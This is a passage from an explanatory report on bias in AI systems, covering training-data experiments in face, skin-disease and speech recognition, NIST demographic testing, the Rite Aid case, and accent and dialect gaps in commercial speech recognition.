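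Published results from live products are harder to interpret. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) cites a study by Kassir and colleagues of a hiring platform that builds fairness constraints into its models. Across about 400,000 candidates and 26 employers, the ratio of selection rates was 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates and 0.98 for women compared with men. Both ratios are well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. However, Kassir and colleagues have ties to the platform, and the ratios don't show what the constraints contributed. Webster also points out that a tool can select groups equally because it cannot tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

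A model can also pass every fairness test on the people it scores while other people never reach it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed candidates through seven stages of a hiring system at Barcelona's public employment agency. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the researchers found none at any stage, so adjusting the model's thresholds could not have helped them.

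## Experiments that change the training data

A fairness constraint mostly shifts a model's mistakes from one group to another. Better training data can reduce the number of mistakes, so one group can gain without another losing. How much new data helps depends on why the model makes more mistakes about one group.

### When more examples help

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts:

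error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. If two loan applicants have identical files and only one repays, any model must get one of them wrong. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the extra error of a model that is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is the error that comes from training on one limited sample instead of another. For example, a speech model trained on six Glaswegians will pick up the quirks of those six speakers.

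More examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces statistical bias. Developers can reduce noise only by learning something new about each person, such as the rent payments of a loan applicant with a thin credit file. If two groups differ in noise, a model without new information can't be expected to have equal error rates for both unless it makes needless mistakes about one of them. Chen and colleagues left out label bias, which calls for better labels.

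As a training set grows, a group's error rate usually follows a curve of this form:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples, α and β determine how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose a speech system has an α of 1 and a β of 0.5. Dialect A has 10,000 recordings and a δ of 4%, so its error rate is 5%. Dialect B has 400 recordings and a δ of 6%, so its error rate is 11%. Another 9,600 recordings of dialect B would cut its error rate to 7%, and the first 1,200 of them would reduce the error more than the other 8,400. Even unlimited recordings of the same kind would leave dialect B at 6%, still above dialect A's 5%.

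Chen and colleagues saw both effects in US census data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. With about 26,000 people, the model still missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The researchers estimated that unlimited data would shrink this gap from six percentage points to about four, but would hardly change the gap in false positive rates, which was about eight points.

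They then looked at where the remaining errors were concentrated. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. A finer breakdown of managerial jobs might therefore help more than extra records, although they did not test this.

A group's size also doesn't reliably predict how well a model works for that group. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up 3% of the data and white patients made up 71%.

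### Removing a group and changing the mix

Researchers can directly vary the data used to train face verification systems. These systems check whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it with their face. A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system reports a match if the two lists are similar enough.

Many researchers train models on BUPT-Balancedface, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. It has 7,000 people from each of four groups, which its makers call African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A companion test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. In half of the pairs, both photographs show the same person.

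In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained one model on all four groups and four others on three groups each, leaving out a different group each time. The table gives percentage accuracy on each group's pairs. The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies.

| Group left out | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 94.0 | 1.05 |
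| African | 80.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 5.79 |
| Asian | 92.3 | 84.0 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 4.31 |
| Caucasian | 91.9 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 | 0.86 |
| Indian | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 1.83 |

Leaving African faces out of the training data raised the error rate on African pairs from 7% to 20%, while the rate for each of the other groups rose by less than a percentage point. Leaving out a group also shrank the training set by a quarter, but this cannot explain much of the increase, since the smaller set barely affected the remaining groups.

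Leaving Caucasian faces out of the training data narrowed the accuracy gap between groups by levelling down. Accuracy fell by almost five points for Caucasian faces and slightly for the other three groups.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the rest of the table. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, kept the training set at 5,000 people with 18 photographs each and tried 89 mixes of the same four groups. Training only on African faces produced a smaller spread than training on equal numbers. Four of the mixes show why. The paper reports the variance of the accuracies, and the spread here is its square root:

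| Training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 3.7 |
| African only | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 3.0 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 3.9 |
| A quarter African, three quarters Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 0.8 |

The two experiments are compatible because accuracy on one group is different from the gap in accuracy between groups. In both, a model needed African faces in its training data to do well on African pairs. Gwilliam and colleagues found that models trained on mixes without African faces got only 55% to 66% of African pairs right, when guessing would get 50%. Training on African faces alone narrowed the gap because it raised accuracy on African pairs by seven points and lowered it on Caucasian pairs by three.

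The spread in results between groups is a bad way to choose between these mixes. Training on half African and half Caucasian faces gave better results for all four groups than training on equal numbers from each of the four groups. Even the two groups missing from the training set did better, but the spread grew. The mix with by far the smallest spread gave the worst results for every group.

Small differences in spread between mixes also mean little. In the paper's opening example, raising the African share from 25% to 30% cut the spread from 3.7 to 2.9. But another mix, with only about 80 of the 5,000 people different from the 30% mix, had a spread of 3.5.

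### What equal counts leave out

BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of Asian, Indian, African and Caucasian people, but its photographs of each group may not be equally useful. Asian and Indian faces tend to fill more of the picture than African and Caucasian faces, which are closer in size to the faces in the test set. The dataset also has about 16% fewer photographs of Indian people than of Caucasian people.

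This may help to explain why a model that Gwilliam and colleagues trained only on Asian faces got just 72% of Asian pairs right, even though models trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces got 75% and 76% of them right. Huber and colleagues cropped and aligned every face before training, which removes much of the difference in size, and in their experiment training on Asian faces clearly helped with Asian pairs.

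Developers must also choose between adding new people and adding more photographs of people already in the dataset. Gwilliam and colleagues added 12,500 photographs to one group at a time, either as five more of each existing person or as ten each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy more than adding new people did in all but one comparison. The benefits also extended to other groups, since extra Caucasian photographs helped with African pairs about as much as with Caucasian ones.

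The choice of which people to include in a training set can affect accuracy even when the number of people stays the same. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, used a classifier to score how typical each photograph was of its labelled group. They then removed half of the African people from the BUPT-Balancedface training set. Accuracy on pairs of African faces was 92.8% when they kept the most typical half and 90.0% when they kept the least typical half.

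They used the same scores to rebalance the whole collection. Their program repeatedly found the group with the lowest average score and removed its lowest-scoring person, favouring people with many photographs. After it had removed 3,500 of the 28,000 people, average accuracy was still 94.8%, and the spread had fallen from 1.39 to 0.97. Removing 3,500 people at random lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points and left the spread unchanged.

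This gain is real but small. Accuracy on African pairs rose by 0.6 points, or 36 pairs out of 6,000, and accuracy on Caucasian pairs fell by 0.5 points. When Neto and colleagues used a related rule to remove half of the people, the spread fell to 0.55, but accuracy was lower for every group than with the full collection. The method also tends to discard people who do not fit neatly into one of the four categories, such as some people of mixed ancestry. The test set uses the same categories, so it cannot show whether the model is now less accurate for those people.

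Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object that most researchers measure success with accuracy figures, which usually assume a separate ideal threshold for each group, whereas a real product applies one threshold to everyone. That threshold is strict, to keep the false match rate (FMR) low. The FMR is how often the system declares two different people to be the same person. It depends on the few pairs of strangers who look most alike, but balancing the data mainly affects the average pair.

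One network can have more even accuracy across groups than another but a less even false match rate (FMR). Linghu and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on BUPT-Balancedface and calculated a Gini coefficient for the FMR, which is 0 when every group has the same FMR and 1 when all the false matches fall on one group. The larger network had a smaller spread in accuracy (0.67 against 0.93) but a higher Gini coefficient (0.88 against 0.64).

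Their alternative to simple balancing changes the training as well as the data. Each round of training pushes apart the lists of numbers that represent the most similar-looking people within the same group. The Gini coefficient fell in all six comparisons, across two network sizes and three test sets, with the best result a drop from 0.64 to 0.34. The networks also became slightly better at recognising the right person.

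The evidence from Racial Faces in the Wild is weaker than it looks because the published coefficients are consistent with about 11 false matches in total. Moving one false match from one group to another could explain the coefficient's fall from 0.64 to 0.58.

Linghu and colleagues also trained an ordinary model on a larger, unbalanced collection. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the Gini coefficient was 0.64 with either balanced or unbalanced training. On another test set, Balanced Faces in the Wild, it was 0.44 with balanced training and 0.82 with unbalanced training. A company that tested only on Racial Faces in the Wild would conclude that balancing the data made no difference.

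### Skin tone and unfamiliar diseases

Models that identify skin diseases from photographs usually learn from archives of mostly light-skinned patients, many with suspected cancer. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin and fell substantially when the pictures came from smartphones or community clinics.

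Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues built Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a test set of 656 pictures covering a range of skin tones. A biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. Their first short paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), reported that existing models did worse on DDI than on their original test sets, and that dark skin and uncommon diseases both contributed. The full study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), reported a drop in AUC of 27% to 36%.

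The researchers then fine-tuned the models by training them further on a small number of DDI pictures, which closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. Dermatologists who judged the pictures by eye also did worse on dark skin, so a larger dataset labelled using doctors' visual judgements could have passed their mistakes on to the model.

*DDI-CoCo* (2024) repeated the experiment and again found that fine-tuning narrowed the gap. It also found a second gap, between lesions that stand out from the surrounding skin and lesions that do not, and fine-tuning narrowed that one too. Both studies fine-tuned and tested models on pictures from the same small collection, so they do not show that the gaps would stay narrower in another clinic or on a patient's own phone.

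Equal numbers of pictures may not be enough here either. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compared a model trained on pictures of skin cancers in lighter skin with one trained on the same number of pictures of darker skin. The lighter-skin model did better. The authors suggest that skin diseases may vary more in appearance on darker skin, or stand out less, and recommend collecting more pictures of darker skin than of lighter skin. More pictures should help with the variation, but if a lesion barely shows in a photograph, a better camera or a different kind of image might help more. The sample was small, and the authors wanted to see whether the result would recur in a larger one.

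Gaps in the diseases covered by training data may be a bigger problem than skin tone. Patients in many clinics have eczema or infections, which are largely absent from cancer archives. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes by testing how well the features learned by a model trained on skin cancers could distinguish other diseases. Its balanced accuracy was 0.62 on familiar cancers and 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14.

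On DDI, where each skin tone has roughly the same mix of diseases, each of the four models' scores for its best and worst skin tones differed by only 0.10 to 0.18. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and another model did worst on the darkest.

Kunwor and colleagues had only 55 to 77 test pictures for each range of skin tones, so chance would produce some difference between the best and worst of the three ranges. The disease and skin-tone tests also used different categories, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare. Still, a developer who adds thousands of pictures of melanoma on dark skin has done little for a dark-skinned patient with eczema. A model that had already learned from a broad range of skin diseases reached 0.41 on the unfamiliar collection with ten labelled examples per category.

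### Forty hours of Jamaican Patois

The largest improvement was in speech recognition. Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, collected 5,110 clips of Jamaican songs, about 42 hours, and transcribed them by hand. They used the clips to fine-tune several sizes of Whisper, an OpenAI speech model that had been trained on 680,000 hours of audio.

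The table shows the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually sung:

| Fine-tuned model | 20 hours of Patois | 35 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Whisper Base | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Whisper Small | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Whisper Medium | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Without fine-tuning, Whisper Large had a word error rate of 0.89 on Patois music, compared with about 0.05 on standard English. Whisper Tiny, about a fiftieth of its size, had a lower error rate on the music after fine-tuning on 20 hours of Patois.

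Madden and colleagues fitted a formula to their results:

WER = 158.06 × M^(−0.255) × D^(−0.269)

M is the number of parameters in the model, the values that training adjusts, and D is the number of hours of Patois. Doubling the hours cuts the predicted WER by about 17%. Halving it through data alone would take about 13 times as many hours, or more than 500. The formula probably predicts too low a WER for very large collections because, without an equivalent of δ, its prediction approaches zero as data is added. It also doesn't reflect a pattern in the table, where going from 20 to 40 hours cut the WER by 25% for Whisper Medium but only 11% for Whisper Tiny.

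The clips were songs with instruments behind the voice, so the results do not show how well the tuned models would transcribe someone talking to a phone. Some of the improvement may come from learning to transcribe music in general. Patois is mainly a spoken language, so fine-tuning may also have taught the models the transcribers' spellings as well as the sounds. But it is hard to explain a fall from 0.89 to 0.30 by these effects alone, and 40 hours is less than a hundredth of a per cent of the audio Whisper was originally trained on.

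### Captioned pictures and synthetic faces

Image search and many image generators rely on models trained on captioned pictures. Such a model can favour one sex overall, for instance by matching too many pictures to the word "man", or it can associate one sex with something else, such as an occupation. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) balanced the training data so that neither sex was more common overall or alongside particular occupations.

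Fine-tuning on the balanced data worked well against the overall preference but less well against the associations. It tended to make the models better at classifying pictures but could make them worse at finding a picture's caption. This loss disappeared with a stronger model and filters that removed low-quality data. That model found the right caption among its first five choices 87% of the time, compared with 86% without balancing.

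Synthetic faces can add people to a dataset without photographing anyone. Zietlow and colleagues used synthetic images to help the worst-served group, with some success. Neto and colleagues describe a study in which Yucer and colleagues started with images of 1,200 people, balanced by race, and generated versions of each person with a different apparent ethnicity. Results became more equal across groups, but overall performance fell.

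Generators of synthetic faces are themselves trained on real faces. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2024) found that generators produced roughly the same mix of sexes, ethnicities and ages as their training data. Face recognition models trained on the synthetic images had performance gaps between demographic groups similar to those of models trained on real images. In medicine, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, cites evidence that image generators can underrepresent dark skin and produce images of skin diseases that are unreliable for diagnosis.

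### Labels, consent and payment

Balancing a dataset by group requires assigning each person to a group. BUPT-Balancedface forces every photograph into one of four categories, and Gwilliam and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes conflicts with how the person identifies. Linghu and colleagues found people in Racial Faces in the Wild who appeared under more than one ethnicity.

Dermatologists usually classify skin with the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light and was not designed as a general scale of skin tone. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that researchers have questioned whether the scale is valid for testing AI and whether raters using it would agree. Errors in Fitzpatrick labels affect both the balancing of the training data and the test of whether the balancing worked.

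Collecting diverse training data can raise problems of consent, as it did for IBM. The company had retrained its face-analysis product after a public test revealed high error rates for darker-skinned women. In January 2019 it released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs from the website Flickr, with measurements of each face and estimates of age and sex. The photographs had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, but the photographer grants such a licence and the person pictured may not know about it.

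NBC News (2019) reported in *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'* that IBM had used people's photographs without their knowledge or permission in a project meant to make face recognition fairer, and that getting a picture removed was very difficult. Illinois residents later sued the company under the state's biometric privacy law.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025) describes Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. They reported their own ancestry, age and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces.

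Requiring consent and payment limits the size of a dataset. FHIBE has about a hundredth as many photographs as Diversity in Faces and a fourteenth as many people as BUPT-Balancedface. It is large enough to measure many gaps but too small to train a face recognition system from scratch, and Sony's terms do not allow general training. The Patois and skin-disease experiments suggest that a collection of this size could be enough for fine-tuning, but the original model would still need much more data. Withdrawal is also simpler for a test set. Sony can delete a photograph from FHIBE, but deleting a photograph does not undo its influence on a model already trained on it.

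## Repeated tests of face and speech recognition products

Overall error rates in face recognition have fallen sharply. Some companies have also made their error rates more equal across groups, while others have made theirs less equal. Newer speech recognition systems have not reliably narrowed the gap in error rates between accents.

### Gender classification in 2017 and 2018

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). This is a different task from recognising who someone is, but companies often sell the two together.

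The test photographs commonly used at the time would have hidden a problem with dark skin. In one US government collection, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker skin.

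The table gives the share of each group that each product got wrong in spring 2017:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Checking sex and skin tone separately would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product misclassified 10.7% of all women and 12.9% of all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The paper calls these rates 1 − PPV, but its totals add up only if the rates are shares of the people actually in each group.

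The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have produced a false difference in accuracy between skin tones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament included both lighter- and darker-skinned members. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one in the other groups, so photo quality cannot explain most of the gap. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, because the products might also have learned from too few examples of these women's hairstyles or facial features.

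Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first test. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and the product with the largest drop now had an error rate of about 4%. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered. These misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

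The difference suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, but nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they might have been improving too. The retest also used the same portraits, which the three companies knew about by then, so improvements on other photographs could have been smaller.

Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had cut error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women. It had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting new data with attention to skin tone, sex and age, and improved the classifier itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) attributes the improvement to balancing the datasets. Microsoft's announcement doesn't support attributing all of it to the data, because it doesn't specify how much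 the better classifier contributed. Measuring the data's effect would require training the old classifier on the new data, similar to controlled experiments in which researchers changed only the training photographs.

The new data probably helped. The Federation of American Scientists also cites a 2011 study in which Western face recognition algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The most likely reason is that developers in each region trained their algorithms on different faces.

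### How NIST tests face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the most consistent record of how face recognition algorithms perform. Companies submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST tests them on unpublished photographs, so a company cannot easily tune its algorithm to the test.

NIST tests both for false matches between strangers and for misses, where an algorithm fails to recognise the right person. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes how the agency measures each:

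| | False matches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Two high-quality portraits of different people | An airport immigration photo and a high-quality portrait of the same person |
| Threshold | Allows about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall | Allows about one false match in 100,000 comparisons overall |
| What can cause a gap | Too few people from a group in the training data | Poor lighting, or a camera at the wrong angle for very tall or short people |

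The false-match test always compares two strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with region of birth standing in for race. This is harder than comparing people at random, because an elderly Ghanaian woman is more likely to resemble another elderly West African woman than a young Polish man.

False matches and misses may need different remedies. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, so more diverse training data could plausibly reduce them. A better camera or better lighting should do more to reduce misses, since an underexposed photograph of a dark-skinned face has lost information that training cannot restore.

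The gaps between groups are fairly small for misses but large for false matches. In the March 2025 results, the most accurate algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 in roughly one in 50 comparisons and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in roughly one in 15,000, a 358-fold difference. Across the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. The Federation of American Scientists notes that newer results on somewhat different tasks show similar gaps.

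These differences matter more when a system searches a list of people. Suppose a shop's camera compares an elderly West African woman with 100 similar women on a watchlist, and each comparison is independent. With a false match rate of one in 50, the chance of at least one false match is about 87%. With a rate of one in 15,000, it is less than 1%. Real systems usually apply a stricter threshold to searches, and NIST warns that some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons. But NIST also expects these gaps to widen in searches where both the list and the people searched for include the affected group.

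The exact ratios are less certain than the pattern. Narrow groups such as West African women over 65 have less data, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds to the noise. Cameras and lighting differ between countries, and the number of photographs filed under the wrong name may differ too. If two portraits of one woman carry different names, a correct match between them is counted as an error. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds differences of about 1.5 times between racial groups. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it may also work with kinds of photographs that NIST does not test.

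### Absolute and relative gaps

Between 2020 and 2025, the lowest miss rate in NIST's tests fell by about two thirds for comparing two good portraits and by about four fifths for searching a large collection of mugshots. By January 2025, the best algorithm for comparing portraits missed about one correct match in 800.

Whether the gaps between groups also shrank depends on how one measures them. Suppose an old version of a product makes mistakes on 2% of men and 4% of women, and a new version makes mistakes on 0.5% of men and 1.5% of women. The new version is much better for women, and the absolute gap has halved from two percentage points to one. But the relative gap has grown, because the error rate for women used to be twice the rate for men and is now three times as high.

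The Federation of American Scientists used NIST's records to track relative gaps in false matches over time. Of the 12 companies behind the 20 most accurate algorithms, it followed the eight that had submitted at least four versions. For each company, it compared West Africans with Eastern Europeans, women with men, and people over 65 with people aged 20 to 35. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed all three gaps. SenseTime's gaps widened, and the other companies had mixed results. Absolute gaps could still fall at companies whose relative gaps did not, because overall accuracy had improved.

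Some companies are therefore able to make their errors more equal without giving up accuracy. But the analysis used correlations, which show how consistently a gap moved in one direction but not how far it moved. A company with four versions also supplies only four data points. Most of the successful companies keep their training data secret, so the results do not show whether they added more faces from West Africa, changed the training method or did both. Klare said NIST's tests had helped the company find and reduce differences between racial groups. If so, measuring the gap was useful even though nobody forced the company to close it.

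For unlocking a phone, the absolute gap matters most. If mistakes happen once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, neither group will notice. But a relative gap on good photographs can become a large absolute gap on poor ones. When the best mugshot algorithm matched kiosk photographs with visa photographs, its miss rate rose about 18-fold, to about one in 30. If difficult photographs multiplied both rates in the example by 18, the new version's error rate would rise from 0.5% to 9% for men and from 1.5% to 27% for women, widening the gap from one percentage point to 18. The Federation of American Scientists reports some evidence that relative gaps also grow as photographs get harder, although researchers have few large collections of poor photographs with reliable demographic labels.

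### Online age checks

Some websites and shops estimate a customer's age from a photograph of their face. NIST also tests the algorithms that do this, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* summarises its results from May 2026. Average errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest algorithms. Innovatrics, for example, reduced its average error for East African men and women to less than 3.5 years.

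NIST also tests whether age estimation algorithms make the right decision, because an average error in years doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. Overestimating a 15-year-old's age can let a child through, while underestimating a 26-year-old's age only makes an adult show identification. One test, Challenge 25, follows the retail practice of asking anyone who looks younger than 25 for proof of age. The German company Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, wrongly passing about 1.7% of underage people, with a margin of error of one percentage point.

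In NIST's age tests, an algorithm from Onfido, which belongs to Entrust, wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men who were old enough to pass to be too young. These false negative rates were the lowest so far for women and the second-lowest for men. An algorithm can therefore be among the best for both sexes and still wrongly turn away men twice as often as women. Companies choose which versions to submit to NIST, and these may be newer than the ones their customers use.

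### Rite Aid

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system reported a match, employees followed customers, confronted them or told them to leave, and sometimes searched them or called the police. Many of the matches were wrong, including one that led employees to search an 11-year-old girl.

The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, lists several problems besides the algorithm. Rite Aid filled its watchlist with poor photographs, and blurry pictures of different people can look alike. It did not test the system's accuracy before or after installing it, or track false alerts. It also failed to teach employees how to interpret an alert, or warn them that alerts could be wrong.

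Rite Aid also put the system mainly in stores in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. This would have caused unequal harm even if the algorithm had been equally accurate for everyone. Suppose an algorithm produces one false alert per 1,000 visits for every racial group, and a chain installs it in 100 equally busy stores, 80 in mostly non-white neighbourhoods and 20 in mostly white ones. The non-white neighbourhoods will have 80% of the false alerts, even though an engineer comparing false alert rates across racial groups would find no gap.

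The FTC found that Rite Aid's face recognition produced false positives more often in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, and it banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. More diverse training data might have reduced this difference, but it would not have made the photographs sharper, improved employees' training or changed which stores had cameras.

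The user's settings can matter as much as the algorithm. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default confidence threshold of 80%, to compare members of the US Congress with a collection of mugshots. It returned 28 false matches, disproportionately of people of colour. Amazon replied that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work, and that the racial mix of the mugshots could have skewed the results. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but many customers will keep the default.

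Having an employee check each match is a limited safeguard. The Federation of American Scientists cites research showing that people often miss an algorithm's mistakes because both struggle with the same photographs. People also tend to be worse at recognising faces of other races, so a human check can add to racial differences in accuracy.

### Speech recognition and the quality of the recording

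In the best-known test of commercial speech recognition, from 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues gave 19.8 hours of recorded speech by Black and white Americans to systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The recordings came from five US cities, and the speakers were matched on age and gender. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and all five systems had a substantial gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, quotes the main results. The systems tested are now more than six years old, so the figures don't show how their successors perform.

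In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024), Li, Cohen and Pakhomov questioned how much of such a gap comes from the way people speak. The recordings of Black speakers in the 2020 test came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection of interviews that different researchers recorded with different equipment. The systems did worst on speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, whose interviews were on magnetic tape. In Rochester, New York, where the recordings were digital, the error rate for Black speakers was close to that for white speakers in California.

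Li and colleagues ran the collection through OpenAI's Whisper model. The word error rate (WER) was 56% for Princeville, about twice the rate for two communities in Georgia. They then tested Whisper on 316 stretches of speech by Black Princeville residents, taken from interviews in a documentary made with professional equipment. The WER was 29%.

This is good evidence that recording quality matters, but it can't show how much of the racial gap recording quality explains. The film was a small sample, and its makers may have selected people who spoke clearly. Princeville's residents also use language differently from speakers elsewhere in the collection. When Li and colleagues trained simple text-prediction models on the transcripts from each place, Princeville's were the hardest for most of the models to predict. Dialect and recording quality therefore varied together, so the film only partly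 separates their effects.

The same experiment showed that training on more diverse data can make a model less accurate on other recordings. Fine-tuning Whisper on the interviews reduced its average WER on other parts of the collection from 34% to 27%, but raised its WER on the film from 29% to 82%. A developer who tested the model only on recordings like those in its training data would have released a version that worked far worse for people from one of the same towns.

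WER can also exaggerate the practical harm. If someone says "on the on the rise" and a system writes "on the rise", two of the five words are missing and the WER is 40%, but the meaning is intact. Li and colleagues used a language model to compare 766 badly transcribed passages with what the speakers had said. About a third were at least moderately similar in meaning. Every word may matter in captions or a court record, but a voice assistant only needs the meaning of the request.

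### Pronunciation and grammar

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided much of the recording problem by using one collection of consistent, high-quality recordings from Washington State. Sixteen people, four from each ethnic group, read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today". The researchers had tested the four commercial systems in 2022, so these results are also several years old:

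| WER | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% | 15% |
| ChicanX (Mexican American) | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Yakama (Native American) | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 points for Apple and Google, two points for Amazon and zero for IBM. But IBM's WER was 14 points higher for ChicanX speakers than for white speakers, a gap that a test limited to Black and white speakers would have missed. Each group had only four people, so one unusual speaker could noticeably change any of these figures. The figures also cannot be compared directly with the 2020 results, because these speakers read single words in a fixed sentence rather than talking in an interview.

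Scott and colleagues concluded that pronunciation was the main source of the gap. They cite, for example, speakers who pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently, or "pin" and "pen" alike. They have little evidence for these particular features. Of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made on the Black speakers' recordings, only 13 coincided with any of the three features the paper gives counts for. The test also couldn't compare pronunciation with grammar, because everyone read the same sentence.

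Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, examined two features of African American English in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 speakers. One was a shortened consonant cluster, as when "test" sounds like "tes". The other was the absence of "is" or "are", as in "she happy", which is a regular part of the dialect's grammar. They used five openly available speech recognition systems, none of them commercial.

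When "is" or "are" was absent, the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 percentage points higher, depending on the system. Shortened consonant clusters raised the error rate by at most about three points, and in most of the systems this effect disappeared under stricter analysis. However, the shortened words themselves were less likely to be transcribed correctly. When both features occurred together, their effects roughly added up, with no clear sign that one made the other worse.

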